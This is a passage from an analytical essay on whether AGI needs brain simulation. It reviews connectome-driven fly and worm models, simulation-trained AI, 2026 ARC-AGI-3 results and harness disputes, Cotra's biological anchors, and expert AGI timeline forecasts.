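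The worm was an early candidate for whole-animal simulation, and the volunteer project OpenWorm has been working on one for more than a decade. In 2024 a Chinese team published BAAIWorm, which connects a model of 136 of the worm's 302 neurons to a soft simulated body and reproduces the animal's zigzag path towards food. The team also fitted the network to recordings of neural activity, so the behaviour didn't come from the wiring alone.

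Flies have attracted more attention, partly because good models of their bodies exist. But lifelike movement doesn't require a brain model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a simulated fly whose artificial neural network learned realistic movement by imitating real flies and being rewarded for success. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's connectome into a controller that also had to learn to move the body.

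Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, made a bolder claim in March 2026, when Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called its simulation "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He didn't explain how the accuracy was measured. Eon's video shows a fly walking to food, stopping to clean off virtual dust, and eating.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained what the brain model contributed. The simple spiking model by Shiu and colleagues turned tastes and dust into activity in a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turned those commands into leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affected turning or speed. The fly's visual system was also running but had little influence on what the fly did.

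The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasts Eon's approach with projects that used machine learning instead of brain data, but the walking of Eon's fly also came from machine learning. One neuroscientist publicly called the video misleading. Eon warned against taking the result as proof that wiring is enough to reproduce everything a fly does, and noted that the model largely lacks learning, hunger and other internal states. "Uploaded" is therefore a poor description, since the model chose among a few actions and other software carried them out.

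Minnick and colleagues tried to rely less on training. Their network of 172,433 neurons included the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, and they tuned none of its parameters. The simulated fly found 95 per cent of the odour sources in nine arenas. When they shuffled the connections between neurons, it found 18 per cent.

This is weaker evidence that the wiring can navigate than it looks, because the team also supplied two hand-written rules. One rule compared the strength of the smell on each side and turned the fly accordingly. The network's output to that rule was a single number, which set whether the fly approached or avoided the smell and how strongly. The body model supplied the stepping pattern.

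Muñoz Arias rebuilt this system and tested the rule. His version found about 23 of 32 sources, fewer than the original. Without the odour rule, it found only two, no better than a random walk. When he kept the rule and fixed the network's number at 1, a shuffled network did as well as the real one. Minnick and colleagues had acknowledged that their experiments don't show that the connectome computes the turn.

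They also gave their fly a simple form of learning by letting a punishment signal weaken certain synapses. After training, none of 20 flies reached the odour. But the flies also learned to avoid the odour when they were punished without it, because most of the neurons that should have responded to smells were active all the time. The fly linked punishment to the smell only after the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent.

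Muñoz Arias connected two complete fly connectomes, one female and one male, to simulated bodies. The networks made the bodies extend their mouthparts in response to sugar and resist when he pushed a leg. The resistance persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors, so it seems to depend mainly on the wiring. But neither network could hold its body upright, make it walk on six legs or keep it stable in the air. He added a ready-made walking controller and a trained flight controller, which the networks could steer.

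He suggests that the coordination may be missing because the maps don't record synapse strengths, electrical connections between neurons or chemical signals, or because the body model has errors. These results support premise 4 for some reflexes and commands, but not yet for a whole animal's behaviour.

Another experiment shows how a trained controller can make a brain model look better than it is. Researchers connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a decoder trained to imitate real flies, and the body walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the decoder.

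### Training in a simulated world

Engineers also train robots and self-driving cars in simulation, but they simulate the agent's surroundings, and the agent itself may be an AI program that doesn't copy a brain. This training is useful only if the skills carry over to the real world. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* gives the example of an OpenAI robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's Cube in simulation and could then, with some caveats, solve a real one.

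Driving is harder to simulate. The self-driving car company Waymo said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Understanding AI reports that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than the average human driver but had trouble following directions from police officers. The essay argues that engineers would have to simulate an officer's brain as well as her body to accurately simulate her directing traffic.

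That goes a little too far, because a car can learn useful responses from recordings of officers directing traffic without a model of anyone's brain. But the recordings have to come from real streets. If every simulated officer uses the same clear gestures, the car won't learn what to do when a real officer waves impatiently, even after another billion simulated miles.

An accurate copy of an experienced driver's brain would largely avoid this problem because the driver learned to drive among real people, but a brain model grown from biological rules would still face it.

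### Working through text

Communicating by text requires far less output than controlling a body, and delays matter less because there is no balance to maintain. A person types only a few characters per second. At a real-time factor of 30, a reply that takes a person one minute would take half an hour, which is tolerable for many kinds of office work.

A brain cannot take in or produce text directly, however. The builders would have to present words as signals from simulated eyes or ears, and work out from the model's motor commands what it was trying to type or say. Implanted electrodes already let some paralysed people produce text in a similar way. Communicating through text would avoid the need for much of the coordination that the fly models lacked, but the model would still have to understand a question well enough to answer it.

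## Whether near-term AGI depends on simulating a brain

The last step of the brain-simulation argument is to infer a date for AGI from a working brain model. If premise 4 is true, the first accurate model of a human brain would be an AGI, so AGI would arrive no later than the model. It could arrive earlier, because engineers might build an AGI by some other method first. Using the date of brain simulation as the date of AGI therefore assumes that copying the brain is the quickest route, or the only one, as Landgrebe and Smith claim.

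### Aircraft and birds

Critics of this assumption often mention aircraft, which fly without flapping. Asimov Press makes the comparison to explain why a large language model (a program trained to continue text) isn't a brain simulation, even when it finishes a sentence as a person would. The model's design differs from the brain's, as a jet engine and metal frame differ from muscles and feathers. Hales used flight to argue that a computed model of flying doesn't fly, but Asimov Press's comparison supports a different claim, that a machine can fly without being a model of a bird.

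Copying a biological system can also take longer than achieving the same ability another way. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight more than 120 years ago, and nobody has yet built a machine that does everything a pigeon does.

But flying is a single ability that is easy to observe, while an AGI needs a great many abilities. A machine could be far better than people at some intellectual work, as an airliner is far faster than a pigeon, and still not be an AGI because of the work it can't do. Airline passengers don't need a plane that can land on a branch or live on seeds, but similar gaps in an AI system might matter to employers.

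AI also depends partly on brains. Artificial neural networks add up weighted inputs, an idea researchers took from neurons in the 1940s, and language models learn from text that people wrote. If people have some skill that rarely shows up in writing, a language model may fail to learn it, while an accurate copy of a brain would have it from the start. Therefore only the abilities of actual AI systems, not the success of aircraft, can show that intelligence is possible without copying a brain.

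### What AI systems do without a simulated brain

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks trained on text, images and practice problems, and none of them simulates a brain. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is one of the more informative tests of what they can do. It puts a system into simple turn-based games without giving it the rules or the goal, so the system has to work these out by trying things, and then win.

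According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, human testers solved all 135 games, while no leading AI model scored even 1 per cent. The score for each level depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a person:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1 per cent on that level, so trying every possible move earns almost no credit.

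Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested with two harnesses, the software that shows the model each position and passes its moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses the record when a game gets long.

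OpenAI had complained about this in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Its GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted such settings if every customer could use them and nobody had developed them for the test. He ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark itself, with good reason. With a hand-made harness, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

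Newer models have improved on Astra's Standard score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports results that the foundation released on 4 December.

| Reported in 2026 | System | Standard harness | With the provider's settings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | None given | The Decoder |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, by OpenAI's own test | The Decoder |
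| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | None given | Faisal |

The Standard column is fairer for comparing companies, but the other is closer to what a customer would get. The best Standard score rose from 0.37 to 81.2 per cent between March and December, and the best score with a provider's settings rose from 38.3 to 100 per cent between July and December.

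GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems even after those systems could finish the games.

Part of the improvement may come from companies training their models for this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July, after the benchmark's format became public. On Witness, a private set of similar games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than that model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Companies had even more time to train later models on the format.

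ARC Prize says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, so even a perfect score would show only a small part of that ability. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

AI systems have done well outside games too, though most of these results come from the companies that sell the systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Anthropic used Claude Fable 5.2 to coordinate more than 1,000 AI agents that wrote a working prototype of an operating system in eight days, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Hindustan Times'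 *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the same model scored 64.9 per cent on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's score and better than most AI systems built to control robots.

Results on ordinary office work are less impressive. The best model on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, scored 53.9 per cent. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of a set of financial analysts' questions correctly on all five attempts. That means it got more than a third of them wrong at least once, and an employer who couldn't tell which ones would have to check every answer.

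OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which game scores don't measure. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. The company reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than an older model on a new version of that test, but this doesn't show how it compares with people.

Experienced users disagree as well. The business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Mowshowitz concluded in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways. Whatever people call these systems, engineers built them without a brain model, which is strong evidence that many intellectual abilities don't require one. The evidence is weaker for abilities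 the systems still lack, such as working reliably on messy tasks.

### The brain as a yardstick

A forecaster can use the brain to estimate how much computing power an AI might need without expecting anyone to simulate a brain. Ajeya Cotra did this in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy to forecast transformative AI, which Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". Her method treats computing power as the main obstacle, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, so the date depends on when developers can afford enough of it.

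Cotra needed to know how much computing it would take to *train* such a system, and she used several facts about biology as reference points, or anchors. The simplest is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for about 30 years, or a billion seconds, that comes to

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations.

Her highest anchor is all the computing that nervous systems did during the evolution of humans, which she put at roughly 10^41 operations. The anchors in between are estimates of how much training a neural network about as powerful as a brain would need. These estimates depend heavily on how long the network must work before it gets feedback on how well it did. If each round of feedback takes a week of work instead of a second, the same number of rounds takes about 600,000 times as much computing.

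Cotra assigned 90 per cent of her probability to the anchors combined and 10 per cent to the possibility that they were all too low. She then estimated how quickly computers would get cheaper, training methods would improve and companies would increase their spending.

Critics questioned whether the brain was a useful yardstick. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that brains and AI programs use computing so differently that you can infer little about one from a figure for the other. The lifetime anchor has predicted poorly when used alone. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, 20 times the anchor, and it wasn't AGI. This doesn't refute Cotra's whole forecast, because she gave that anchor little weight.

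*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* summarises a review in which the economist David Roodman objected to how Cotra combined the anchors. She took a weighted average of their probabilities, as if they were rival theories. Another method treats them as separate measurements of one quantity and looks for the value that fits them all. The two methods can give very different results. If one anchor gives an estimate of 10^30 operations and another 10^36, each with a standard deviation of two powers of ten (a factor of 100), averaging gives a 15 per cent chance that less than 10^29 is enough, while combining them as measurements gives about 0.2 per cent. Averaging seems better when the anchors are rival theories, since a compromise between two theories may fit neither. But the answer then depends on how much weight each theory gets, which is a matter of judgement.

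In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that larger training runs would produce the current AI boom. He thinks her central forecast of AGI in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had already moved her median to about 2040 in 2022.

One reason is that training methods improved faster than she assumed. Her draft assumed that the computing needed for a given result would halve roughly every three years, a reduction of about tenfold in a decade. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that for language models it halved about every eight months, which would be a reduction of more than 30,000-fold in a decade. Neither figure depends on how much computing a brain does, so even a perfect estimate for the brain would have left a large error in the predicted date.

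Some forecasters now base their forecasts on what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task can be, in human working time, for the model to complete it at a given success rate. The AI Futures Project uses these measurements to estimate how much computing an "Automated Coder" will need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method still extrapolates a trend, which could fail if long tasks require something that short ones don't.

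### Forecasts by different routes

Asimov Press expects the first human brain emulation "not in the next few years, but likely in the next few decades". It uses the term for a digital brain in a virtual body that behaves just as a biological brain would. No existing model of any animal includes everything Asimov Press says this would require, and the forecast depends on further breakthroughs and enormous investment, especially in brain mapping. Only a few hundred researchers worldwide are working on the problem.

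Forecasts for AI by other routes vary much more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026 that asked a panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. To qualify as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

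The cost limit could delay AGI by this definition even after a system has the required ability. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817. Spread over all 135 games, that would be $139 per game, about eight times what a human tester could earn for one. The run used only some of the games, so the actual cost per game was higher.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Condition or limit |
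|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov Press | A human brain emulation that behaves like a real brain | Within "the next few decades" | Breakthroughs and very large investment |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050 | Only if it happens before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80% |
| Median superforecaster, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | 2047 | The same, also 80% |
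| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Covers software engineering only |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Covers software engineering only |

The last two dates come from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), and the project's August update moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. Some of the gap between 2028 and 2050 exists because the forecasters were asked to predict different things. An AI could replace programmers years before it outperformed the best lawyers and accountants.

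The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 per cent chance that it does gives a rough overall chance of 40 per cent by 2050, and the panel's 25 per cent for 2039 becomes about 20 per cent. These figures are approximate because the panel's median answers needn't come from the same person. They still show that Alexander goes too far if he means that hardly any informed person expects AGI as late as the 2050s.

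The experts may be underestimating the pace of AI progress, however. They expected the longest time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed. In an earlier round of the same panel, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Faisal writes that ARC Prize has pointed to reported AI-assisted proofs about two of these problems, the Navier-Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. If mathematicians confirm that either proof solves its problem, the panel was much too cautious about mathematics, though not necessarily about other professions.

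Individual forecasters also revise their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Their dates are best read as summaries of recent evidence, and a year of slow progress could make them later again.

### If the brain route fails

Suppose someone gives brain simulation a 5 per cent chance of producing AGI by 2040 and gives all other methods together a 40 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, and treating the routes as independent is a simplification. The chance that at least one succeeds is

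1 − (0.95 × 0.60) = 0.43, or 43 per cent.

If brain simulation then turns out to be impossible, the chance falls only to 40 per cent. It would fall much further for someone who had relied mainly on the brain-simulation argument. Their new estimate should rest on the other evidence, which could still support an early date. To conclude that AGI is far away, they would need a reason to think the other methods will fail too.

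Some objections to brain simulation could also be reasons to doubt near-term AGI. If Landgrebe and Smith were right that emulating the brain is the only route to AGI, an obstacle to emulation would be an obstacle to AGI. But missing synapse data don't slow down a company training a language model.

AGI might even arrive before a working brain model and help to build it, which would reverse the order the argument predicts. Google's PATHFINDER already helps researchers trace neurons, and a more capable AI might help them work out how synapses change. Asimov Press's author first became interested in brain emulation as a way to make advanced AI safer, but is now less sure that it will help because AI is developing so fast.
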